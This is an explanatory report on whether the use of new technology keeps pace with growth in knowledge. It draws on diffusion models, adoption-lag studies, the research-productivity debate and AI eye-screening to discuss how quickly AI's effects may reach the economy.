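# The assumption that growth in knowledge is closely followed by growth in the use of new technology

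## What does the assumption say, and who relies on it?

Economists and historians of technology distinguish what people know how to do from what they actually do. The gap matters whenever someone infers what effects a discovery will have from the discovery alone, as people now often do with artificial intelligence (AI). Screening for diabetic eye disease shows how wide the gap can be.

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices anything, so doctors advise an eye exam every year. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that analyses photographs of the retina and decides, without a physician, whether a patient needs a specialist. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any branch of medicine, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and in trials with 900 patients it flagged 87.2% of those who had the disease and cleared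 90.7% of those who did not. American clinics have had a billing code for such exams since 2021. Yet *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had an AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Use was probably higher by the end of that period, since part of it came before the billing code. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that about 40 million Americans should have the yearly exam, and that even in rich countries more than half of patients miss it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* found better access to testing in underserved populations with such software.

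So the method worked, a regulator had checked it, a company was selling it and insurers had a way to pay. Someone who concluded in 2018 from the regulator's decision that diabetics across the country would be screened would have relied on the assumption, usually unstated, that growth in scientific and technical knowledge soon brings similar growth in the use of new technology.

### From knowledge to use

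Knowledge here means the stock of findings and techniques that anyone has worked out, whether or not they are used. An invention is the first working form of a new method or device. Innovation turns an invention into a product or process that others can use, which for the eye software meant something a clinic could buy and legally run. Adoption is the decision of one person, firm or country to start using a technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption among possible users. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, also distinguishes adoption from diffusion, and calls diffusion "neither automatic nor guaranteed".

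One reason is that adopters usually modify a technology. In one of WIPO's examples, a digital inventory system built for supermarket chains may need major changes before a corner shop can afford it. Many technologies also require complementary investment, meaning the equipment, skills, reorganisation and rules needed before they bring a return. Cars needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops as well as car factories. Some of what adopters lack is tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained by practice that is hard to write down or pass on.

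Researchers often measure the delay as an adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place. This lag covers only the time to first use. Intensity of use, or how much adopters use a technology once they have it, can follow a quite different course. The historian David Edgerton (2002) gives an example in *De la innovación al uso*. Americans and Europeans first used vacuum cleaners at about the same time, so the adoption lags for the two continents would be almost the same. But many electrical appliances only became as common in English homes in the 1950s as they had been in American homes in the 1920s.

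The eye software looks similar. Its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have adopted it, but the share of patients screened stayed tiny. People in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. But *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms that use OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment" and warns against equating quick adoption with an immediate change in productivity.

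Economists who care about output therefore look at technology in practice, the level of technology used in production rather than the best level known. They often measure it by total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. This measure is rough, but a technique that nobody uses cannot raise it.

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, take unusually long to get from their first user to a visible effect on the whole economy. These are technologies that many sectors use, that keep improving and that prompt further inventions. A growing literature puts AI in this class. A general-purpose technology is more likely to be widely used eventually, because so many people could gain from it. But this is a poor reason to expect it to spread quickly, because a great many firms must each make their own complementary investments.

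### Three claims in one

The assumption combines three claims. *Short delay* is the claim that a technique that comes into use does so soon after someone works it out. *Equal growth* is the claim that use grows at the same percentage rate as knowledge. *Eventual use* is the claim that every technique that people know and could profit from eventually comes into use. If knowledge grows steadily and every useful technique enters use after the same short delay, all three claims are true, which is probably why people seldom distinguish them.

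Growth in knowledge and growth in the use of new technology can easily differ, though. Suppose the world knows 100 useful techniques in year 0 and the number doubles every ten years, reaching 3,200 in year 50 and 6,400 in year 60. Three countries use these techniques in different ways.

| Country | How it takes up techniques | In use, year 50 | In use, year 60 | The only claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
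| A | Starts with all 100 in use; adds five new ones a year, each within a year of discovery, and ignores the rest for good | 350 | 400 | Short delay |
| B | Takes up half of all techniques, each 50 years after discovery, and never the other half | 50 | 100 | Equal growth |
| C | Takes up every technique, but the wait keeps growing: a discovery of year 10 enters use in year 20, one of year 30 in year 60 | 566 | 800 | Eventual use |

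Country A is always prompt but falls further behind every year. Over the decade, its technology grows by 14% while knowledge doubles. Country B's use of technology grows at exactly the same rate as knowledge, but it uses only one in 64 known techniques. Country C wastes nothing, but its technology doubles every twenty years instead of every ten.

Evidence for one claim may therefore not support the others. A dataset of adoption lags contains only technologies that somebody adopted, so the lags could be very short even if many techniques were never adopted. Edgerton thinks many never were, since he believes few innovations ever reach wide use.

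The claim that useful techniques are eventually used depends on what "useful" means. If a technique counts as useful only once people use it, the claim is true by definition. If usefulness is tested independently, for example by whether the technique would have been profitable when it was discovered, the claim can be false, because something better may arrive before people adopt the technique. The London Review of Books (2007) describes the Rolamite, a bearing patented in 1967 that the press celebrated as a rare new basic mechanical device. It was used in airbag sensors, but its most ingenious applications never came, probably because programmable chips soon did the same jobs more cheaply.

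### Where the assumption enters unspoken

Growth theory contains the assumption in its purest form. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a model in which research drives long-run growth, and many later models descend from it. Knowledge in the model is a number, A, which counts the designs for machines that researchers have produced so far. Output is

Y = H^α · L^β · (x₁^(1−α−β) + x₂^(1−α−β) + … ),

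where H is the skill (human capital) that goes into production, L is labour, α and β are fixed shares, and each x is the quantity of one type of machine, with one term for every design in existence. In equilibrium firms supply every type in the same quantity x, because otherwise they could raise profits by shifting capital from the types they make most of to those they make least of. The sum then collapses to A equal terms:

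Y = H^α · L^β · A · x^(1−α−β).

On the model's steady growth path, H, L and x stay constant, so output grows at the same rate as A. Each design is used as soon as it exists, and at the same level as the oldest machine in the economy. Short delay, equal growth and eventual use therefore all hold.

The assumption comes from how Romer set up his model; he offers no evidence for it and did not need any. A firm that buys a design can turn capital into the new machine at once and at a fixed rate. The model adds up the separate contributions of the different machines, so an extra dollar's worth of trucks has no effect on what computers contribute. No machine depends on another being in place first, as cars depended on roads, and none becomes obsolete. Romer called the absence of obsolescence unrealistic and left machines that depend on one another for later work. The assumption probably does little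 harm to his study of what determines the pace of research. It does more harm when someone uses the model to estimate how soon a burst of discoveries will affect output.

The same article also helps to explain why the assumption seems natural. Romer contrasts designs with skills. A design is what economists call nonrival, meaning that one firm's use of it doesn't limit another's, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it. Skills belong to particular people, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Much of what adopters need is more like a skill, but it is easy to think of knowledge as a design and suppose that, because it can be everywhere at once, its use will be too.

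In forecasts about AI, the assumption tends to enter through test scores. Language models often master difficult benchmarks, the field's standard tests, very quickly, which seems to imply that the economy will soon feel the effects. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) finds the economic impact still highly uncertain and attributes this to a poor match between the tests and the tasks people do for pay. It also describes exposure, the measure usually used to link capability to economic value, which estimates how much time current models would save workers. An exposure score describes what happens if workers use the model, so a forecast for a particular year also needs an estimate of when they will use it. A forecaster who leaves that estimate out in effect assumes no delay, much as Romer did. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) compared what AI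 agents can do with what people use AI for in nine occupations and found capability ahead of adoption.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan matches each stage with a different measure: benchmarks for methods, studies of how much a tool improves people's work for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the later stage in which organisations adapt. A model that passes the bar exam has done well on a benchmark, but lawyers' daily work does not consist of answering bar exam questions.

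OpenAI calls this gap the "capability overhang". Its *Ending the capability overhang* defines the term as the difference between what AI tools can do and how typical users are using them, and accepts that better capabilities alone do not produce economic gains. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it by the value that people, businesses and countries capture, which differs from use because someone may use a tool heavily and gain little. OpenAI sells these tools, so it has an interest in treating the gap as value that customers have yet to gain. Some of the gap may exist because the tools do worse in ordinary work than in tests.

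Historians make this mistake about the past. In *The Shock of the Old*, his global history of technology since 1900, Edgerton complains that the history of technology is mostly written as a history of inventions, organised by when they first appeared. Such histories place steam power around 1800, though it mattered more in 1900, even in England. They associate the 1940s with the atomic bomb, but Hitler's army took more horses into Russia than Napoleon's had, as Edgerton points out in *Technology and Its Discontents*, published in strategy+business. A history of use would emphasise different dates and places, giving Spain, Greece and Argentina a much larger part. Edgerton extends the point to science, warning against confusing changes in knowledge with the knowledge people are using.

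Edgerton wants to keep the history of invention. In an interview with the publisher OUP, he asks only that historians stop conflating it with the history of use. He also does not treat wide use as proof of importance, because a widespread technology may be only slightly better than its alternatives. A writer in the London Review of Books identifies a real limit in his account, which is that he does not consider that the persistence of old machines may mark a lull between waves of change. His distinction between invention and use would still hold in that case, because historians would need it to describe a fast wave as much as a slow one.

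Governments have acted on the assumption too. In the 1950s Lord Cherwell, an adviser to Churchill, successfully argued against modernising Britain's railways, saying that helicopters and other transport would make them less important. Helicopters already worked by then, but Cherwell was wrong about how much they would be used.

### What turns on it for AI

With AI, the assumption largely determines how soon people expect the benefits. A model that can find a disease early helps only the patients whose clinics use it, so forecasts of better health or faster economic growth depend on diffusion, and usually on intensive use as well. Harms that come from widespread use, such as job losses across an occupation, would follow the same timetable. Other harms could arrive sooner, because one determined adopter of a dangerous capability may be enough to cause them.

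The length of the delay also determines how much time people have to adapt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. If use trails knowledge by a decade, officials can write rules based on what happens to early adopters, but if it trails by a few months, they have to decide before most of that evidence exists.

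## If knowledge grows faster, must use grow faster too?

Romer's model uses a single number for both knowledge and its use. Nelson and Phelps (1966) had separated the two a generation earlier, in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They wrote A for technology in practice and T for the "theoretical level of technology", the level that practice would reach if diffusion took no time. Output in their model depends on capital and on A times labour, so doubling A raises output as much as doubling the workforce. T measures knowledge in the same units, by what people could produce if they used all of it.

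Nelson and Phelps thought education mattered most in jobs that keep changing, whereas growth theory at the time treated it as something that makes a person better at a fixed job. They pointed out that better-educated American farmers took up profitable innovations earlier, though they granted that some educated farmers simply came from prosperous and progressive families. A farmer who can judge what he reads in a farm journal runs less risk in trying something new, while one who can't does well to wait until his educated friends have made it work. Their two short models built on this idea describe what happens to the level of technology in use, A, when the level of knowledge, T, grows at a steady rate λ.

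### Three ways for use to follow knowledge

The simpler model has a fixed delay:

A(t) = T(t − w).

Technology in use today (A) equals the knowledge (T) of w years ago, and more schooling shortens w. If T has always grown at the rate λ and w is constant, A also grows at λ and stays at a constant fraction of T, equal to e^(−λw). This suits delays that last the same time however many techniques face them at once. For example, a drug trial that has to follow patients for ten years takes that long whether one drug is being tested or a thousand.

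Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with it. They thought it unreasonable that the delay should have nothing to do with how profitable the waiting techniques are. In their other model, users close a fixed share Φ of the gap each year:

dA/dt = Φ · (T − A).

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology in practice, Φ · (T/A − 1), which has no upper limit. With Φ at 5% and knowledge at eleven times the level of practice, A would be growing at 50% a year. This makes the model correct itself. If A grows more slowly than T, the gap widens, a wider gap speeds up A, and the process continues until both grow at λ. Setting the growth rate equal to λ gives the ratio at which they settle:

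A/T = Φ / (Φ + λ).

A third form looks like a small variation on the closing gap, but it behaves very differently when knowledge speeds up. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, set the closing gap against what they call logistic diffusion:

(dA/dt)/A = g + c · (1 − A/T).

Here g is users' growth from their own innovations, and c is the speed at which they catch up. The term in brackets can never exceed 1, so A can never grow faster than g + c, however much unused knowledge there is. If λ is below g + c, A settles at a constant fraction of T, (g + c − λ)/c. If λ is above g + c, A/T shrinks towards zero as practice falls further and further behind knowledge.

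The ceiling arises because an economy far behind the leader benefits less from the leader's technology. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that technologies very different from what people already use may be difficult to adopt. For instance, a method designed for an economy with many machines may be of little use in one with few.

### A jump in the growth of knowledge

Suppose T is 100, A is 71.4, and knowledge has been growing at a rate λ of 2% a year. A fixed delay of 16.8 years produces this situation, as do a closing gap with Φ = 0.05 and the logistic form with c = 0.07 and g = 0. These parameters were chosen to give all three models the same starting point, and nobody has estimated them for a real economy. Now suppose λ jumps to 10%, as it might if AI took over much of scientific research.

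| Years after the jump | Knowledge, T | A with a fixed delay | A with a closing gap | A with logistic diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| 10 | 272 | 87 | 114 | 100 |
| 20 | 739 | 138 | 260 | 165 |
| 50 | 14,841 | 2,766 | 4,950 | 1,031 |

With a fixed delay, the jump has no effect on A for the first ten years. A reaches 87, as it would have without the jump, because production is still using knowledge from before it. Someone watching only output would see no sign that science had sped up. Almost seventeen years after the jump, growth in A rises at once from 2% to 10% and stays there. But A remains at 19% of T, down from 71% before the jump.

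Under the closing gap, use starts to grow faster at once, because every new discovery widens the gap and so attracts more adoption. Growth in use reaches about 7% after ten years and 9% after twenty, and approaches 10%, while A settles at a third of T. Whether use then follows knowledge more closely than before depends on the measure. Practice was 16.8 years behind knowledge before the jump and is only 11 years behind in the long run, but the unused share of T rises from 29% to 67%.

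Under logistic diffusion, growth in use more than doubles in the first decade, to 4.4%, and reaches 5.4% after twenty years, but it can't reach 7%. This economy stays ahead of the one with the fixed delay for about 24 years, then falls permanently behind it. By year 50, practice is at 7% of T and lags it by nearly 27 years, and the lag grows by at least three years every decade.

Faster knowledge brings faster use in all three cases, but not necessarily the fivefold increase that the assumption requires. The logistic case can fall much further short of that than it does in the table. With c = 0.014 and g = 0.016, the economy would start from the same place but have a ceiling of 3%, so no leap in knowledge, however large, could add more than one percentage point to the growth of use.

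For A to stay at 71.4% of T after the jump, the fixed delay would have to shrink from 16.8 years to 3.4, Φ would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.25, and c would have to rise from 0.07 to 0.35. Each is a fivefold change, as is the rise in the growth of knowledge. Anyone who expects use to stay at the same percentage of knowledge is therefore also expecting adoption to become five times faster, and needs a reason for that beyond the discoveries themselves.

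The model that fits depends on what limits adoption, which differs between technologies. Real cases are probably mixtures. For example, a hospital may have to wait a set time for trial results and then be able to retrain only so many staff a year. Nelson and Phelps suggested combining their two models, so that a technique's chance of adoption would depend on both its age and its profitability.

Steady past growth is little help in choosing between the three equations. An economist with a century of data from this imaginary economy before the jump would find that practice grew at 2% a year throughout, and could fit any of the three perfectly. The long history of knowledge and use growing together is therefore weak evidence that they would do so after a jump. Separating the models requires either a change in λ or users at very different distances from the best technology.

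### What 84 countries show

Countries are at very different distances from the technological leader, and Benhabib and Spiegel used this to test the closing gap against the logistic form. They calculated total factor productivity for 84 countries in 1960 and 1995, took the United States as the leader, and measured each country's capacity to adopt by the average schooling of people over 25. Their equation has an exponent, s, which they estimated from the data. The equation becomes the closing gap when s is −1 and the logistic form when s is 1.

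Their main estimates of s were 2.3 and 3.2, depending on whether they allowed for growth common to all countries. They could not reject a value of 1, and they could reject values of zero or less only at the lenient 10% level. When they replaced schooling in 1960 with average schooling over the period, s was close to 1, but they could no longer reject zero. These results favour the logistic form but are not conclusive.

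The logistic form implies that a country with too little schooling will fall ever further behind. Benhabib and Spiegel put the threshold in 1960 at 1.78 years of school per adult, though other versions of the equation give values from 1.29 to 2.75. Twenty-seven countries were below 1.78, and 22 of them fell further behind the United States over the next 35 years. But of the 56 countries above the threshold, excluding the United States, only 27 gained on it. By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly to 1.95 years, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

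The threshold was therefore much better at picking out countries that would fall behind than countries that would catch up. Benhabib and Spiegel say the comparison isn't a formal test, and they estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth that it then "predicted". Their figures also show that productivity was lower in 1995 than in 1960 in eight of the 22 laggards, among them Zambia, Senegal and Mozambique. Neither model allows for that, since slow adoption can reduce growth to zero but can't make people worse at using the technology they already have. Something else, perhaps war or bad government, must have pushed productivity down in those countries, and it may have held back others too.

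Applying any of this to a leap at the frontier is an extrapolation. The test used American productivity as T, which is itself technology in practice, so the countries were catching up with methods already in use on a large scale. They could buy the equipment and hire people who knew how to run it. Firms facing a technique that is new to the world have nobody to copy, which should make adoption harder, but they have far more schooling and capital than Nepal had in 1960. The leader's own productivity grew only about 1.5% a year over the period, so the data include no λ close to 10%.

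Singapore and Taiwan rose fastest in the sample, from about 30% of the American level to almost 80%, with productivity growing at 4.3% a year for 35 years. This doesn't prove that a limit exists, and new technology might raise one if it does. But 4.3% is less than half the rate at which knowledge grows after the jump in the example, even though these two had a large stock of proven methods to copy. In models of explosive growth from AI, technology in use, and not only knowledge, has to grow at rates well above any in this sample.

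### Measuring knowledge by its use

All of these tests are harder because nobody can observe T directly, so economists often use productivity as a substitute. The best-known example is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* starts from the identity that economic growth equals the number of researchers times the productivity of each. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of total factor productivity divided by research effort, which it measures as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has gradually declined. Research productivity by this measure has fallen by a factor of 41, or by half every 13 years.

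The calculation uses growth in A to measure growth in T. This is sound if use keeps pace with knowledge, so the study relies on the assumption this report examines. The worked example illustrates how large the error could be. Suppose that knowledge grew faster because there were five times as many researchers, each as productive as before. With a fixed delay, measured growth would stay at 2% for almost seventeen years, and a statistician would conclude that research productivity had fallen by four fifths. With a closing gap, the error would be about 30% after ten years and would then fade. Under logistic diffusion, it would be 56% after ten years and would never drop below 30%.

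Errors of this kind probably can't account for all of the long decline in research productivity. Research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year. If that growth was steady, a constant delay of seventeen years would make research productivity look about half its true value in every year, which lowers the level but doesn't create a downward trend. A ceiling on adoption could create one, but it would explain the whole decline only if knowledge were growing 23 times as fast as in the 1930s. If knowledge grew at 2% a year then, it would have been growing at 46% a year by the early 2000s. It is hard to believe that so much useful knowledge is going unused.

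Bloom and colleagues can also reply more directly, because much of their study covers particular technologies, whose progress they can measure without using economy-wide productivity. These cases differ in how much they depend on diffusion.

Computer chips are the strongest example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of 35% a year, but by 2014 keeping this up took 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start. Other industry-wide ways of counting the relevant research give factors between 8 and 26. Slow adoption can't explain this increase, because the transistor count measures what manufacturers can build, however many chips they sell.

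Approvals of new drugs are nearly as good a measure of knowledge. They come years after discovery, but the count doesn't depend on how quickly or widely the drugs are then used. Between 1970 and 2014, American drug companies' research effort rose ninefold, and the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell by a factor of five.

A new treatment saves lives only when doctors use it, so its spread matters a good deal when research is measured by death rates. Bloom and colleagues divide the years of life saved from a disease by the number of publications about it. For cancer, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial in 1985, and just over one in 2006. But the number of trials was growing fast, so many of those in the later count may not yet have affected deaths. The same measure rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, which suggests that progress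 in a field can become easier before it becomes harder.

Crop yields have a similar weakness, because they are averages achieved on American farms and so reflect both what plant breeders know and what farmers do. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research on better seed rose by a factor of six for wheat and 23 for maize and soybeans, but yield growth did not rise to match. If one also counts research on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity still fell for maize, soybeans and wheat but rose slightly for cotton.

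The particular cases therefore support the view that steady percentage gains require more and more research, most clearly in chips. But they don't show that total factor productivity is a good measure of knowledge. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that it is a very bad one, because economic statistics reflect the adoption of innovations rather than the innovations themselves. American total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. If total factor productivity measured knowledge, then knowledge in Italy shrank between 1970 and 2019, a period in which the country's output per person doubled.

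Their examples show slightly more than they claim, because total factor productivity misses some use of technology as well as some knowledge. Crop yields and life expectancy also improved between 1973 and 1982, and both depend on techniques that people were using. Wikipedia has an enormous number of readers but adds almost nothing to measured output, and may have reduced it by displacing encyclopedias that people paid for. These omissions are a reason for caution with Benhabib and Spiegel's results too.

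Guzey and colleagues also object to the unit in which Bloom and colleagues count ideas. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Bloom and colleagues had already conceded that ideas have no natural unit and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. In a reply printed with the critique, they say that exponential growth is what matters because living standards in rich countries have grown exponentially. They also find it implausible that the effective number of researchers working on chips was the same in 1975 and 2005. Guzey and colleagues agree that the number grew, but think the size of the increase is much less certain than it looks, because the industry may have lost talented people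 to software and much of the research that chip firms pay for has little to do with transistor density.

A better approach is to measure the two steps separately. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out that slow growth implies scarce ideas only if ideas and output grow one for one. They linked patents to census records for all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, then measured how many patents firms get for their research and how much growth goes with those patents. Patents per dollar of research have risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents; by the 2010s, it could expect about 4.8% more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth has not weakened, but the growth that patents don't explain has declined.

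If that is right, the problem lies somewhere between ideas and output. Fort and colleagues raise the possibility that firms gain less than they used to from other firms' ideas, which this report would call slower diffusion. However, patents cover only some ideas. The ideas that drive growth may be ones nobody patents, and those could be getting scarcer.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, offers a different explanation. It finds that research now raises the productivity of the firm that does it by more than it used to, but that new ideas also make rivals' technology obsolete sooner. If so, the level of technology in practice could rise slowly even when knowledge grows quickly and firms adopt it promptly, because so much of each gain replaces an earlier one.

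The disagreement affects what to expect from AI that does research. If Bloom and colleagues are right about the economy as a whole, a shortage of researchers is limiting growth, and the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes that a very large supply of artificial researchers would remedy this. If Fort and colleagues are right, more discoveries might do much less for growth. (The group employs Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors.) Given the evidence from chips and drugs, Bloom and colleagues are probably at least partly right, and the two problems can easily exist together.

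Some macroeconomists deal with the difficulty by modelling invented and adopted technologies as separate stocks, as Diego Comin and Mark Gertler did in *Medium-Term Business Cycles* (2006). In each period firms adopt some fraction of the technologies not yet in use, much as the gap closes in Nelson and Phelps's model, except that the fraction depends on how much firms spend on adoption. In a recession firms expect less profit from a new technology, so they spend less on adopting it and adoption slows, even if research continues as before. Anzoategui and colleagues (2019) estimated a model of this type for the United States and concluded that a significant part of the fall in productivity after the 2008 financial crisis came from weak demand, which led firms to cut back on developing and adopting technology. The stock of invented technologies in these models has to be inferred, because no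 statistical office counts it.

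## How long do discoveries take to reach wide use, and is the delay shrinking?

Economists and medical researchers have usually measured one part of the delay between discovery and wide use at a time: from a scientific result to a product, from an invention to its arrival in a country, or from arrival to wide use. Their estimates range from a few years to well over a century, and much of that variation comes from where each study starts and stops counting.

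### From a scientific result to a product

Adams (1990) estimated in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* that academic research takes roughly 20 years to affect productivity in manufacturing. Adams measured accumulated academic science and tested how well it explained the productivity of different industries. The delay was about 10 years for academic work on technology and about 30 years for science that reached an industry through other industries.

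*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common delay before science passes between universities and firms averages three years, much less than Adams's 20. Industrial scientists therefore probably know of a result long before it affects output, and most of the 20 years probably go into turning the result into something useful and getting firms to use it.

Edwin Mansfield, an economist who surveyed American manufacturers, counted only as far as the sale of a new product, and his delay was about seven years. His is one of 23 studies that Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, collected in order to find out how long medical research takes to reach patients. They concluded that few of the studies were comparable. Five of the results show why:

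| Counting starts with | Counting ends with | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research | Sale of a manufactured product | 7 |
| Discovery of a drug | Sale of the drug | 12 on average, range 10 to 17 |
| Publication of research | A British clinical guideline | 8 (median), range 0 to 49 |
| The science that made a drug possible | Sale of the drug | 28 on average, range 11 to 67 |
| First description of a treatment | A very highly cited study of it | 24 (median), middle half 14 to 44 |

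Three of the studies arrived at 17 years, the time people often say medical research takes to reach practice, but they measured different things. Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborns back through four generations of cited papers. Artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies to breathe, took 13 years, intravenous feeding took 21, and the other three took 17. In Wratschko's book on the drug industry, 17 years is the top of the range in the table's second row. Balas and Bohen's study comes closest to what people usually mean, because it is the only one of the 23 that ends with use in practice. They added together other researchers' estimates for successive stages rather than following any treatment all the way, and because one of those estimates was a range, their total is 17 to 23 years.

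The value of research depends heavily on how long its findings take to reach use. A study of British research on heart disease estimated the yearly return from better health at 13% if the delay is 10 years, 9% if it is 17 and 6% if it is 25. A short delay doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years without evidence that it worked.

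These averages also leave out research that was never put to use. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) began with 101 articles, published in six major science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new way of treating or preventing disease. By 2003, randomised trials had tested 27 of these ideas, and 19 had done well in at least one trial. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of the five was in extensive use. The 24-year median in the table comes from a 2008 article by some of the same researchers, which worked backwards from treatments that were already prominent and is discussed in Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research*.

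If successful treatments often take 24 years, some of the 101 ideas may still have been in development in 2003. But even if another five came into use later, nine out of ten would never have been used. This is weaker evidence against the idea that discoveries are eventually used than it might seem, because a promising finding is not yet a useful technique, and many of these ideas probably didn't work. The dozen or so that succeeded in at least one trial but still had no licence are stronger evidence against the assumption.

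### The S-shaped curve

Once a product exists, its use typically grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Zvi Griliches gave economists their standard picture of this in 1957, when he plotted the share of corn land that farmers in different American states had planted with hybrid seed. He described the spread in each area with a logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt))),

where t is time, K is the ceiling, b sets the speed and a sets the date. Growth is fastest when use has reached half of its ceiling.

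The slow start can last as long as the rapid growth that follows. If use climbs from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in ten years, then on the same curve the climb from 0.1% to 10% takes almost eleven. Defining "first use" as 1% of the ceiling instead of 0.1% therefore adds five years to the adoption lag. Early growth is a poor guide to the final level of use. Far below the ceiling the curve is almost exactly exponential, so a technology that will end up with a tenth of the market can look just like one that will take all of it.

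*Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) points out that Griliches gave no theoretical reason for using this curve. Griliches also didn't explain why the farmers in an area didn't all switch at once, but he did explain why some areas started late. Hybrid corn has to suit the local soil, climate and pests, so seed companies had to develop different varieties for different places. It was profitable to start where farmers grew a lot of corn and where each visit by a salesman could reach a large farm. Farmers elsewhere had to wait for seed that would grow well on their land, however much they had heard about hybrids.

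Mansfield supplied a theory in 1961, in a study of twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. He supposed that firms learn about an innovation from other firms that already use it. If P is the share of firms using it and firms meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P). The share of users then grows according to

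dP/dt = n · P · (1 − P),

where n reflects how likely a newly informed firm is to adopt. The solution is a logistic curve. Growth is slow at first because few firms can pass on the news, and slow at the end because few remain to hear it. It is 25 times as fast when half of all firms are users as when 1% are.

David preferred to assume that everyone knows about the innovation but that it isn't yet profitable for everyone. A machine with a high fixed cost may be worth buying on a large farm but not on a small one, and as its price falls, smaller farms will buy it. Comin and Mestieri (2013) explain in *Technology Diffusion* that such differences between firms can produce an S-shaped curve, as can firms copying one another.

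A good fit to the curve therefore doesn't show what causes the delay, and the cause affects whether the delay is likely to shrink. If firms are slow to adopt an innovation because they haven't heard of it, the telephone and the internet should have removed most of the delay. But if they are slow because it isn't profitable, faster news won't shorten the delay much, and they need a cheaper or better version.

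The logistic curve also describes the number of users, while economic effects depend on how much they use the technology. Comin and Mestieri report an attempt to fit the curve to measures that include intensity of use, such as cars or computers per person. It fit poorly in 53% of 3,921 cases, each covering one technology in one country. The most common problem was that the ceiling kept rising, as it did for cars, televisions and personal computers.

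### How long inventions take to reach other countries

Griliches and Mansfield each studied one country. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. National statistics seldom go back to the first user, so they inferred the date of adoption from the way use grew later. Leaving out an adjustment for wages, their equation is

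log(use) = constant + log(GDP) + trend + b · log(t − T),

where T is the year of adoption. The slope of the last term is b/(t − T), which makes it ten times as steep five years after adoption as fifty years after. If a country's use is still rising steeply, after allowing for its income, it probably started recently. Comin and Hobijn took the trend and b from American data and assumed that they were the same everywhere. For steam and motor ships, which they date from 1788, the method gives adoption in 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

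The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries only 18%. Later studies used the same approach with more technologies and got similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) reports an average of 42 years for 25 technologies, and a WIPO working paper reports 41 years for 31 technologies.

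The assumption that the curve has the same shape everywhere seems reasonable. When Comin and Mestieri let the shape differ between countries, they could not reject a common shape in 94% of cases. A more serious weakness is that researchers had to discard many of their estimates. Comin and Hobijn dropped about a third and WIPO dropped 43%, because the estimates were too imprecise or put adoption more than ten years before the invention. WIPO had telephone data for 139 countries but could use only 49. The method tends to fail where records begin late or where growth was erratic, as in some African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war.

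The choice of technologies is even less random. Comin and Mestieri picked their 25 from a database of 104 partly because they had spread widely in both rich and poor countries. The average wait is therefore for successful technologies in countries with fairly orderly records, and it would presumably be longer if the sample included failures.

### Are the delays getting shorter?

Newer technologies appear to reach countries much sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. WIPO puts the average lag at almost 50 years for the telegraph, about 36 for the car and under 20 for the mobile phone, while its working paper gives 51, 39 and 14 years. Third-generation (3G) mobile networks took seven years and 4G took two. Electric vehicles are an exception, at 37 years.

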